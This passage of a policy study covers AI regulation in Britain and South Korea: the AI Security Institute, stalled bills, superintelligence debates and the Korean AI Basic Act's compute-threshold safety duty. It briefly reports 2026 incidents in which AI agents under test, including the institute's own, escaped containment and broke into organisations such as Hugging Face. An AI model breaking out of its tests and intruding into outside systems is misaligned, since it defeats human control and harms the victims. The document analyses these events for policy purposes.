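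Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat peer, later counted that only 7 of the report's 259 paragraphs, under 3%, dealt with existential risk. The committee gave the subject little space because members judged it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and highly likely that they would not within a decade. They thought a catastrophe that killed thousands of people in Britain was unlikely within three years, though they could not rule it out. They considered cyberattacks, disinformation and child abuse images more urgent. They also feared regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, one of their main recommendations was that the new institute adopt stronger governance and transparency rules to prevent this.

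Strasburger's count leaves out the paragraphs on catastrophes short of extinction, so it somewhat understates the members' interest. Their reasoning is weaker where it relies on a three-year horizon, because Britain took four and a half years to turn its 2019 white paper on online harms into the Online Safety Act. Even if a danger is unlikely for three years, a government that waits until it becomes likely to start drafting a law will be too late.

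### The promised bill

Labour won the election in July 2024 with a manifesto that promised binding rules for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for the parliamentary session, repeated the promise more cautiously. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, planned a bill that would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties and make the institute an independent body established by statute. The bill would therefore have dealt more with catastrophic risk than with AI in general.

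The bill never appeared. Kyle postponed the consultation several times, and in 2025 ministers instead discussed a larger bill that would also settle a bitter dispute over the use of copyrighted works to train AI. Newspapers reported that ministers were reluctant to act before the Trump administration.

The original plan's narrow scope had also disappointed people concerned about other harms. One witness told a parliamentary committee that the government described the scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the plan to do nothing useful about systems such as ChatGPT, and pointed out that the government's AI growth plan did not mention human rights. Some Conservatives disliked the delay. Lord Colgrain complained in January 2026 that it left companies unable to prepare for the rules or to assume there would be none.

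### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's priorities, and said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". When Sunak launched the institute in November 2023, his office had promised that it would study every kind of risk, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control.

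Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. The Ada Lovelace Institute was alarmed that ministers had explicitly excluded bias. The timing suggested that ministers wanted to please Washington. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked excessive regulation of AI, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. The emphasis on security also suited the institute, which had already hired specialists in hacking, biology and machine learning.

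Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrats' spokesman on technology, later called the renaming inexplicable and said it muddled two distinct concepts. Elizabeth Rough of the House of Commons Library notes in *AI safety* (2026) that the government had defined safety as preventing accidental or deliberate harm from AI. "Security" more naturally suggests protection from enemies and criminals, which would leave out a model that escapes control by accident.

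In practice the institute kept working on loss of control and dropped bias. It still tracks abilities that could help a model evade human control, and it runs a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced systems under control. The drafters of the EU's code of practice took discrimination off their compulsory list a month after the British change, and the Trump administration renamed its own institute in June. Within five months, three governments or their experts had narrowed what they meant by AI safety, and each gave less weight to bias.

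### What ministers told the House of Lords

Peers raised the lack of an AI law five times between January and July 2026. In the first debate, on 8 January, the Conservative Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked how the government would keep advanced AI controllable (Hansard, 2026). The head of MI5, the domestic security service, had recently warned of autonomous systems that might evade human oversight. Fairfax wanted Britain to prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil and to seek an international ban. The campaign group ControlAI had helped Fairfax and some other speakers prepare.

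Lord Leong, for the government, replied that the institute had tested more than 30 models and that companies had used its findings to strengthen their safeguards. He argued that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use", where data protection and equality law already covered decisions about jobs and credit. Clement-Jones asked whether that gave a "free pass" to the developers of general models. Leong answered that AI has many layers, from data centres to applications, and that the government was still working out which to regulate.

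On 29 January the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Several peers who shared his fears opposed his remedy:

- Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, thought a moratorium unenforceable. He preferred to give the institute a statutory basis and to consult on a legal duty for companies to open their models for testing.
- Lord Markham, a Conservative, argued that a secret superintelligence project would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. He feared that Britain would tie its own hands while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on.
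- Baroness Neville-Jones, also a Conservative, saw no prospect of American support while Trump was president. She wanted researchers and companies to report to the British government on what they were doing.

Hunt answered the doubts about an agreement by citing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has ratified. He also recalled Baroness Harding's argument about embryo research. In the 1980s a committee under Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, when nobody could keep one alive for more than about two days. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and it gave British researchers a stable framework for decades. The case is good evidence that lawmakers can regulate a technology before it exists. It is a weaker guide to enforcement, because embryo researchers worked in a few licensed clinics and laboratories, whereas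 the leading AI companies are mostly abroad.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, described the institute's tests, its alignment fund and its leadership of an international network of similar bodies. According to Hansard, she said she was "unable to speculate on any further legislation".

Five days later Leong told peers that the government would "legislate where necessary" and that the institute tested models against "clear red lines", including self-replication and deception. If a model crossed one, the institute could tell the company and warn ministers, but neither the institute nor ministers had legal power to stop the model's release. In the same exchange, according to Hansard, Viscount Colville of Culross asked whether Britain might copy California and require developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk. Leong replied with figures on investment and training.

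### A reason for something else

In May 2026 the government presented a new legislative programme that left out the promised AI bill but included a bill to let businesses test new products under relaxed rules. On 4 June Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, opened a debate on the case for a general AI law. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, asked why the government had dropped its commitment on the most powerful models in favour of "a weaker approach". Clement-Jones called the commitment a manifesto promise "abandoned without explanation".

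Lloyd had almost finished when Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, pointed out that she had still not explained the change. According to Hansard, she replied that AI has many applications, that existing regulators know their own sectors, and that laws such as the Online Safety Act already cover some uses.

These are good reasons against a single regulator for everything from legal advice to heart medicine, which Harper himself opposed, but they don't explain why the government gave up a bill on a few developers. The medicines regulator has no particular knowledge of whether a general-purpose model can deceive its testers, and no authority to find out. The institute has that knowledge but isn't a regulator. Ministers pointed to the regulators and the institute, but neither placed any specific duty on the developers of the most dangerous models.

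On 16 July a peer observed that the institute could not compel companies to cooperate. The minister answered that the government relied on the institute's advice and would act if it found a gap in the law (Lords proceedings, 16 July 2026).

The case for the institute is still substantial. Ministers set it up in months, whereas Sunak's successors have not even consulted on a bill in more than two years. It can pay for specialists whom most regulators could not attract. Lloyd told peers that Anthropic and OpenAI had changed their safeguards because of its findings. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so an early British law might have had little effect on how they build their models. It could, however, have set conditions for selling those models in Britain, as the EU has done for its own market.

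### Access by permission

In spring 2026 Anthropic gave the institute early access to Mythos. Tarassenko told the June debate that no other government organisation outside the United States had received it. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, took this as proof that AI companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first and need no new regulator. He added that red tape would favour large firms.

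Tarassenko instead concluded that a future government with Trump's views could close the institute overnight, because it was a unit inside a government department. He had proposed a private member's bill to make the institute an independent statutory body, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot that decides which bills get time for debate.

In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not offered the institute access to a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Martha Dacombe, in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (2026), wrote that the institute's earlier access had depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials suspected, of the US government. This lack of access weakens Young's argument, because the incentive that produced access in spring had not done so again by autumn.

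A statutory right of access would have helped only partly. Ministers could have fined Anthropic or kept the model off the British market, but the company may not have planned to sell it there. They could not have overruled American officials, who had already restricted two of Anthropic's models. Even so, a legal duty would have forced the company to give British testers access or risk losing British customers, a choice it did not face under the voluntary arrangement.

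### After the break-ins

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer, just before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She also challenged him over Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who had taken a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She called this a clear conflict of interest, and it was close to what the Lords committee had feared in 2024.

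Three days later, Narayan (2026) gave Parliament a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update*. He acknowledged that AI could pose a serious risk to public safety if it advanced faster than the means to control it. He promised £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to build a government team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents. He also pointed to new official advice on using agents safely and to a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill for essential services. He announced no duties for AI developers.

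Narayan wrote in the statement that existing best practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents", but also that every organisation the agents had broken into met its own country's cyber security standards. If the victims had already followed the rules, the failure lay with the people running the tests, and the obvious legal remedy would be to require them to contain their agents. The bill he cited instead puts its main duties on potential victims such as hospitals and power companies. The government was in a poor position to demand stricter rules for testers, since the institute's own test agents had misbehaved too. Narayan said the institute was tightening its controls.

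### A bill to ban superintelligence

The day after Narayan's statement, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They asked Burnham to build a "coalition of the willing" and to seek a treaty while Britain chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

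The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Its second reading was scheduled for 13 November, but it had little chance of passing without ministers' support. Nobody can yet say which systems would count as superintelligent, so a court might be able to recognise an offence only after somebody had committed it. Tests for particular abilities, such as self-replication or automated AI research, would be easier to apply.

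Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws its members from both Houses. Three days after the letter, he published the committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report deals mainly with discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting redress when nobody can tell how a system reached its decision. According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), the committee concluded that Britain needed a new law and an oversight body covering the whole chain from developer to user.

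Both initiatives would come to focus on developers. A committee concerned with biased decisions wants someone to examine a system during design and before it goes on sale, and people who fear uncontrollable models want much the same. Ministers preferred to regulate AI at the point of use, which obstructed both initiatives.

### "Effectively banned"

At the Labour Party conference in late September, Narayan gave a new reason not to legislate. He said Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. He added that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

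Lawyers doubted this. In *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026), John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Developers may train on material they own or have licensed. Training on other people's work without permission can infringe copyright, but the normal consequence is a civil lawsuit from the owner, and a developer with enough money could take that risk or buy licences. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing knew of no leading case on the question. The nearest, Getty Images v Stability AI, did not settle it because Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence Stability AI had trained its model in Britain.

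The Getty case shows a larger weakness in Narayan's argument. Copyright law can discourage a company from training in Britain, but it doesn't stop the company from training a superintelligence elsewhere and offering it to British customers. It also does nothing about a system that escapes from an American laboratory.

The government is also trying to end the shortage of computing power, so the shortage is a weak safeguard that would disappear if this industrial policy succeeded. Narayan put Britain's data centre capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts, but an official estimate had already reached 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024, and capacity may reach between 3.3 and 6.3 gigawatts by 2030. Narayan wants some of that capacity to support British models.

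Narayan wrote to the business committee on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). A Foreign Office minister gave a more guarded answer to a written question about superintelligence on 28 September, repeating that Britain regulates most AI at the point of use and describing the institute's work with other countries.

### The Commons takes it up

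The House of Lords had debated superintelligence twice in January. The Commons held its first debate on regulating advanced AI later, after Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, secured one in which he planned to ask for restrictions on superintelligent AI and an international agreement. Two Welsh news outlets disagree about its date. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) announced it for the evening of 26 October, while *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) was still describing it as forthcoming on 18 November. Either date is about three years after the Bletchley summit.

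Select committees moved faster. On 13 October the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then heard from the institute and senior officials. Five weeks later it published its findings in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Its Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members praised the institute but wrote that it "is not a regulator". They noted that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute sees a model before release, or that anybody acts when it disagrees with the company.

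They identified ten gaps in the British framework. Lawmakers elsewhere have at least partly filled seven of them:

| Gap in Britain | Rule adopted elsewhere |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harm | California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk numerically |
| No legal right of access to models | The European Commission can test a model itself |
| No independent check of safety claims | Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 |
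| No duty to produce safety evidence before release | Large developers in California must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model |
| No compulsory incident reports | The same three states set deadlines for reporting |
| No power to stop a model | The Commission can withdraw a model from the European market |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | California protects employees who report catastrophic risks |

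The other three gaps are in controls on models that companies use internally, safeguards for open models that nobody can withdraw after release, and compensation for victims. Few laws anywhere deal with these well.

The committee hoped to persuade ministers with an economic argument, as its report's title shows. Members cited estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but argued that people won't adopt a technology they don't trust, and that the summer's break-ins had damaged that trust. They also thought Britain could earn money by exporting AI testing and assurance. The Lords committee of 2024 had seen attention to extreme risk as a threat to growth, but the Commons committee presented rules on that risk as a condition of growth. Its claim is plausible for hospitals and banks, which worry about liability, but the number of people using chatbots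 has grown quickly without such rules.

### A line in the sand

On 30 November Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, asked Burnham about companies that use AI to improve AI. Burnham was appearing before the Liaison Committee, which consists of select committee chairs. He replied that AI might soon improve itself in ways that people could neither fully understand nor be sure of controlling, and that he wanted countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

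Burnham gave four principles for an international agreement. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, perhaps from inside their laboratories. Developers should build AI for good purposes and keep it away from people who would misuse it. The first three match gaps in the committee's report. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the principles, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that some people in the laboratories were asking for intervention.

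His main evidence was a letter from the institute, dated the day before. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research warned that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though they stressed that they were uncertain. They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, and cautioned that clear proof of a sharp acceleration might come only after it had begun. Ministers had cited the institute's expertise for three years as a reason to wait, but its leaders were now warning that waiting for clear evidence might mean acting too late.

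The three conditions that Sunak's government had set for legislation were also close to being met. The institute doubted that existing safeguards would be enough for coming models, Anthropic had reportedly withheld a model, and a Commons committee had found no adequate legal powers. But Labour had never adopted those conditions, and Burnham did not respond with a bill on AI developers. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reported that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and put the subject at the top of Britain's G20 agenda, aiming for an international compact. He also ordered reviews after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he said criminals or others had carried out with AI tools. Ministers planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but the amendment would only commit them to reviewing whether the bill should cover government services.

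Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the G20 presidency to seek safeguards against loss of control, but warns that Britain needs the United States and China to take part. Trump's opposition to robust regulation makes American support doubtful. An international agreement would reach the companies that matter most, while a British law could at best govern what they sell in Britain. But Parliament could pass a British law without Trump's consent, and ministers could argue more persuasively for rules abroad if they had already accepted them at home.

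By December 2026 ministers were speaking about catastrophic risk and loss of control as openly as any other government in the five systems, but they had left both to an institute with no power over companies. The institute had stopped focusing on bias, which older equality law still covered. Data protection law still covered privacy, although Parliament had relaxed that law's limits on automated decisions in 2025. Concerns about competitiveness helped keep the promised bill from becoming law, but MPs on the business committee later began to argue that growth depended on rules.

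## Merging nineteen bills: South Korea

On 26 December 2024 South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. The act covers AI of every kind, whereas the bill that British ministers kept postponing dealt with only a handful of developers. Only the EU had passed a comprehensive AI law before. Most of the Korean act promotes the industry, but one article puts a safety duty on companies whose systems took a very large amount of computing power to train. The US Congress has discussed rules of this kind since 2023 without adopting any. The Korean duty attracted little attention while the Assembly was combining nineteen bills into one.

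### How a committee alternative is made

When several bills cover the same ground, the committee's staff compare them clause by clause, and a subcommittee negotiates a common text, called the committee alternative, with the ministry that will apply it. The full committee then votes not to send the original bills to the plenary and proposes the alternative in its own name. The Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee did this for the AI bills on 26 November 2024, according to DataGuidance's *South Korea*. The plenary votes only once, on the whole text.

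The Assembly treats the original bills as reflected in the alternative, so every sponsor can claim some credit for the result. Jo In-cheol, a Democratic Party member from Gwangju, did so after the vote. His bill had included support for an AI industrial cluster, a goal of his home city, as Asia Economy's *Jo Incheol* reported.

This procedure favours provisions that most of the bills share. A concern that appears in only one or two bills is easy to drop, because the sponsor still gets credit and nobody has to vote against it in public. But negotiators can also keep a rare clause, or add one that no bill contained, if nobody in the room objects strongly. Whether an unusual concern survives therefore depends more on how many members would object to it than on how many asked for it.

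### "Permit first, regulate later"

The Assembly had twice failed to pass an AI law. A bill to promote the AI industry, filed in November 2019, lapsed in 2020. Park Cheol-eung reported that the National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, warned about discrimination and surveillance and asked the Assembly to add protections to any such law. Several members of the next Assembly filed new bills from 2021 onwards, and in early 2023 the committee merged them on the advice of the Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry).

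The merged bill followed the principle "permit first, regulate later". Companies could develop and launch AI products freely, and officials would step in if a product proved harmful. Even a separate AI liability bill, filed that February, opened by calling AI "a top policy task for national survival", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2023).

Byoung-il Oh, who heads the digital rights group Jinbonet, objected in an article for APC, an international network of such groups, that the merged bill contained neither duties to control risks nor remedies for people harmed by AI. He cited recruitment software that public bodies had not properly checked and a project in which two ministries gave a private company 170 million facial images without consent. In 2021, 120 organisations had called for a national supervisor, risk assessments and a way to seek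 redress. In 2023, the Human Rights Commission asked the Assembly to delete the principle of allowing AI first and regulating it later.

Permitting AI first and regulating it later makes some sense for harms that officials can correct afterwards, such as a badly labelled advertisement. It makes very little sense for a model that helps somebody release a pathogen, because the regulation would come after the deaths. The critics could have argued this, but they campaigned on rights and documented harms that were already happening in South Korea. The bill never reached the plenary and lapsed in May 2024. *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map* cites Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, as saying that worries about generative AI and deepfakes had prevented its passage.

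### The hearing and the bills

The new Assembly started again and had ten proposals by September 2024, when the committee held a public hearing. According to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024), the ruling People Power Party put industrial promotion first, while the opposition Democratic Party gave more weight to safety. Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG's AI research institute, asked for a minimal set of standards that lawmakers could refine later. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor, wanted only basic principles in the statute and separate rules for each sector. Yoo Seung-ik of the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy wanted effective enforcement.

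Neither LG's researcher nor the other two represented the view that the most capable models might be dangerous in themselves. Civic groups' main example of a safety problem was deepfakes, which had become a national scandal that summer after Telegram users made sexual images of women and schoolgirls. Choi Min-hee, the Democrat who chaired the committee, urged members to consolidate the bills.

On 1 November four civil society organisations complained that most of the eleven bills then before the Assembly promoted industry, according to MLex's *South Korea civil society groups demand AI law contain more safety* (2024). Less than four weeks later the committee merged nineteen bills. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) lists five from the ruling party, twelve from opposition members and two with sponsors on both sides. The opposition also had a majority of seats, so it could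 have insisted on a stricter text. Oh counted only two meetings of the review subcommittee, and wrote in a second article for APC that no lawmaker had fought for citizens' safety and rights.

### "High-impact" AI and the missing prohibitions

The Act's central term, "high-impact AI", came from Lee Hae-min, a former Google employee who belongs to a small opposition party. She explained it in Asia Economy's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*. European law uses the term "high-risk" AI and mainly regulates the companies that supply or use it. Lee wanted the Korean law also to protect people who never use the product, such as a celebrity whose voice was used to train a voice model. She acknowledged that the two terms cover much the same industries.

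The Act's list of high-impact uses, in the translation by CSET (2025), *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, includes energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring, loans, the assessment of schoolchildren, and the safe management of nuclear materials and facilities. The nuclear entry covers AI that helps to run a reactor, but not a general-purpose chatbot that gives a terrorist advice on building a weapon. The EU's 2021 proposal had the same gap.

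Civil society groups wanted a list of prohibited uses like the EU's. Lee replied that "You cannot regulate imagination" and that other laws could add detail later. His argument is weak against the European bans, most of which cover things that companies or police forces can already do, but stronger against a ban on something like superintelligence, which nobody can yet define precisely. Because the Act has no chapter on prohibited AI, a later Assembly cannot simply add either kind of ban to an existing list.

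### The judiciary committee's doubts

The alternative reached the Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 17 December, three days after the Assembly impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reported that members wanted to pass the bill quickly, but some objected to parts of it.

Kim Yong-min, a Democrat, criticised the clause that exempts AI for defence and national security. He feared that a government could use it to exempt almost anything, and asked whether it would allow tracking lawmakers' locations, as had happened during martial law. He suggested treating defence AI as high-impact instead. Yoo Sang-im, the science minister, answered that the Assembly could pass a separate law on defence if necessary. Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party complained that the science ministry's power to investigate companies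 had not been in any of the original bills.

A culture ministry official then asked for a requirement that developers disclose lists of their training data. Kim Hyun, a Democrat, called this unacceptable. Yoo said that the acting president had settled the matter that morning and the official seemed not to have followed the proper hierarchy.

| Clause | Who wanted it or where it came from | Result |
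|---|---|---|
| State support for the AI industry | Most of the bills | Kept |
| "High-impact AI" | Lee Hae-min | Kept |
| List of prohibited uses | Civil society groups | Left out |
| Disclosure of training data | Culture ministry, civil society groups | Left out |
| Defence and security exemption | Added late, according to Oh | Kept |
| Ministry's power to investigate | In none of the original bills, according to Park | Kept |
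| Safety duty above a compute threshold | No publicly known sponsor | Kept, with the threshold left to a decree |

### Article 32

The last of these clauses became Article 32. Operators of AI systems whose training used more than a set amount of computation must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the science ministry on what they have done. Unlike the rules on high-impact AI, these duties apply whatever the system's use, so they cover general-purpose systems that could contribute to a catastrophe.

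Reporters credited Lee Hae-min with "high-impact AI", but no lawmaker or ministry became publicly associated with Article 32. It was not among the three headline points of the Ministry of Science and ICT's press release on the vote, *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), which were the new institutions, support for industry, and trust in high-impact and generative AI. Asia Economy's account of the judiciary committee's debate doesn't mention it either. The EU's compute test was an obvious model for the clause. The science ministry negotiated the text and had to set the compute threshold, so it may well have proposed the clause, but that is a guess.

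The clause survived because no Korean company was close to training a system at the scale of the largest American ones, so the duty threatened nobody with influence over the negotiators. They also left the threshold to a presidential decree, which postponed the only question that companies might have fought over. They dropped the training-data clause, which would have affected every Korean developer of generative AI.

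The decree set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California and ten times the EU's. By outside estimates, xAI had already used more than that to train Grok 3 and Grok 4 when the Act took effect in January 2026, but officials reportedly knew of no system, Korean or foreign, that met the standard. This may be partly because the standard also depends on how advanced and how risky a system is, so computation alone is not enough. Few developers publish their training figures, and the ministry largely depends on them to come forward.

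The penalties are also light. The law firm Cooley lists fines of up to 30 million won, about $21,000, for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative, or failing to comply with a corrective order or an inspection. A company that neglects Article 32 therefore pays no fine until it refuses a ministry order to comply. The ministry can also suspend a dangerous service, which would matter much more to a large company than the fine.

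The hypothetical company whose escaped agent broke into a hospital had trained its model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the Korean compute threshold. If it offered the model in South Korea and the ministry judged the model risky enough, the company would have to set up a system for dealing with such incidents and report on its safety work. Unlike the three American state laws, which set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, the Act sets no deadline for reporting the break-in itself.

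The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank usually sympathetic to the technology industry, wanted the Assembly to remove the compute test. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* argued that computation does not reliably predict risk, and that the government's safety institute should test systems in use and publish the results. Gavin Newsom made the same argument about computation against SB 1047, and it is partly right. But tests of systems in use would miss a model that escapes during development, and without Article 32 the Act would have no safety duty based on a system's power rather than its purpose.

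### The safety institute

That institute opened in November 2024, the same month the committee finished merging the bills, and Article 12 of the Act gave it a legal basis. The science ministry said the institute deals with risks from AI's technical limits, human misuse and loss of control. The Act gives it only general tasks, such as analysing risks, developing ways to evaluate them and cooperating with other countries. South Korea therefore dealt with loss of control much as Britain did, by assigning it to experts who cannot compel a company to do anything.

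The Korean institute also gets access to models later than the British one does. By August 2026 it had evaluated 42 models, none of them before release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). It had no legal or institutional channel for receiving unreleased models. The ministry replied that few governments publish evaluations of commercial models, and that the institute had done so for Kanana, a model from the Korean company Kakao. Publishing evaluations helps customers, but it could not have prevented accidents like those of 2026, which happened while companies were still testing.

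### The fight over the decree

The Act left many details to the decree, so the argument continued through 2025. At a committee hearing in February, Park Sung-ho of the Korea Internet Corporations Association asked for the clauses supporting industry to take effect first and the regulatory clauses two or three years later, according to Asia Economy's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. He objected that companies could not tell whether their AI was high-impact. He also warned that officials could start an inspection based on a complaint, even a false one from a competitor. At the same hearing, the government cited a 2024 survey that put South Korea 1.3 years behind the United States in AI.

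In March the Center for Free Enterprise, a Korean think tank, published Jeon's *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향* (2025), which pointed to the cheap but powerful model from China's DeepSeek and to Donald Trump's repeal of Joe Biden's AI order. Both made strict rules look like a bigger disadvantage for a country trying to catch up. In October CCIA (2025), an association of mostly American technology companies, complained that the draft decree did not properly separate the duties of companies that build AI from those of companies that only use it in their services.

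The companies' complaint about vagueness was fair. The science ministry missed its own June 2025 deadline for a draft, published one in September, and opened the formal consultation only on 12 November, ten weeks before the Act took effect. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, the cyber risk specialist Seungmin Helen Lee reports that 98% of 101 AI start-ups surveyed in December 2025 did not feel ready. But the complaint applies least to Article 32, which applies only above a numerical threshold that no start-up was likely to reach.

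In April 2025 members of the Democratic Party, which won the presidency in June, proposed a bill to suspend some of the AI law's regulatory clauses. In September the Human Rights Commission sent the speaker a resolution urging caution, according to MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025). The commission argued that the clauses were needed to keep AI safe and transparent from the planning stage onwards.

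Civil society groups thought too little regulation remained to suspend. They called the draft decree "virtually non-existent" as regulation, while companies said it would damage competitiveness (Sangeun Lee, *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, 2025). On 29 December, a coalition of unions, lawyers and rights groups asked the government to adopt the Human Rights Commission's recommendations on the decree (Human Rights Education Center ONDA, *Korea CSO Joint Statement*, 2025). Members of the civil society coalition later told the Heinrich Böll Foundation that the commission's views had no influence, and that the ministry and its agencies were reviewing assessments of AI's effect on basic rights behind closed doors (*AI Governance and Information Rights*).

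Bae Kyung-hoon, the minister who had to settle this, had asked for minimal standards at the 2024 hearing, when he worked for LG. He kept the duties but promised not to impose fines for at least a year after 22 January 2026. Companies had asked for this mostly because of the rules on labels and high-impact AI, but the delay applies to all fines under the Act. Because the same law covers the largest foreign developers, a concession to start-ups worried about labelling chatbots also relaxed enforcement against those developers.

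The Assembly passed an amendment to the Act on 30 December 2025, before the Act took effect. The amendment reorganised the presidential AI committee, encouraged public bodies to buy AI and gave more attention to people who have difficulty using it. The decree for the amendment would add farmers, jobseekers and other groups to that category, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The remaining provisions were due to start on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

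### After the incidents

Between 22 June and 3 August, members filed nine further bills to amend the Act, which Ahn Se-jun lists in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (2026). Two deal with the kind of danger seen in the incidents. Kim Hyun's bill, filed on 25 June, almost a month before OpenAI's disclosure, would require companies to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. On 3 August Kim Sung-won, whose earlier bill was one of the original nineteen, proposed that the state designate and supervise models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety.

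According to Ahn's summary, Kim Sung-won argued for the bill because the Act had only general rules on high-impact AI and no adequate safety system for dangerous models. Article 32, which was supposed to provide part of such a system, had been in force for six months. Kim, who had sponsored one of the bills behind the Act, evidently thought the article was inadequate.

The other seven bills cover subjects such as labels on AI-generated images, training data, public bodies' security, workers and children. The committee can merge all the bills again, and the same incentives would apply. The two safety proposals may meet more resistance this time, because a bill on agents would affect Korean companies that sell them, whereas Article 32 cost Korean companies nothing in 2024.

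The government responded by speeding up. Jung Hyun-jung's *통제 이탈·자기개선까지* (2026), an article in the trade newspaper *Electronic Times*, described concern shifting from bias and deepfakes to agents that act in the real world and systems that improve themselves beyond human control. By then the heads of leading American companies were calling for slower development. On 1 October Ha Jung-woo, the vice-chair of the presidential AI committee and a former Naver researcher, accepted that AI had become more dangerous but rejected a slowdown. According to Park Jong-jin's *국가AI전략위 "AI 속도조절 없다"* (2026), he thought South Korea needed its own safe frontier models to join the top three AI powers. He proposed improving verification and control faster than the models.

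The government's priorities were already clear from its AI action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), where none of the twelve strategy areas has safety in its title. Ha's position is reasonable as long as South Korea is behind, because a pause by it alone would not slow OpenAI or DeepSeek. The position becomes harder to defend if the plan succeeds, because Korean companies would then be training systems above 10^26 operations and the ministry would have to enforce Article 32 against the firms it had subsidised.

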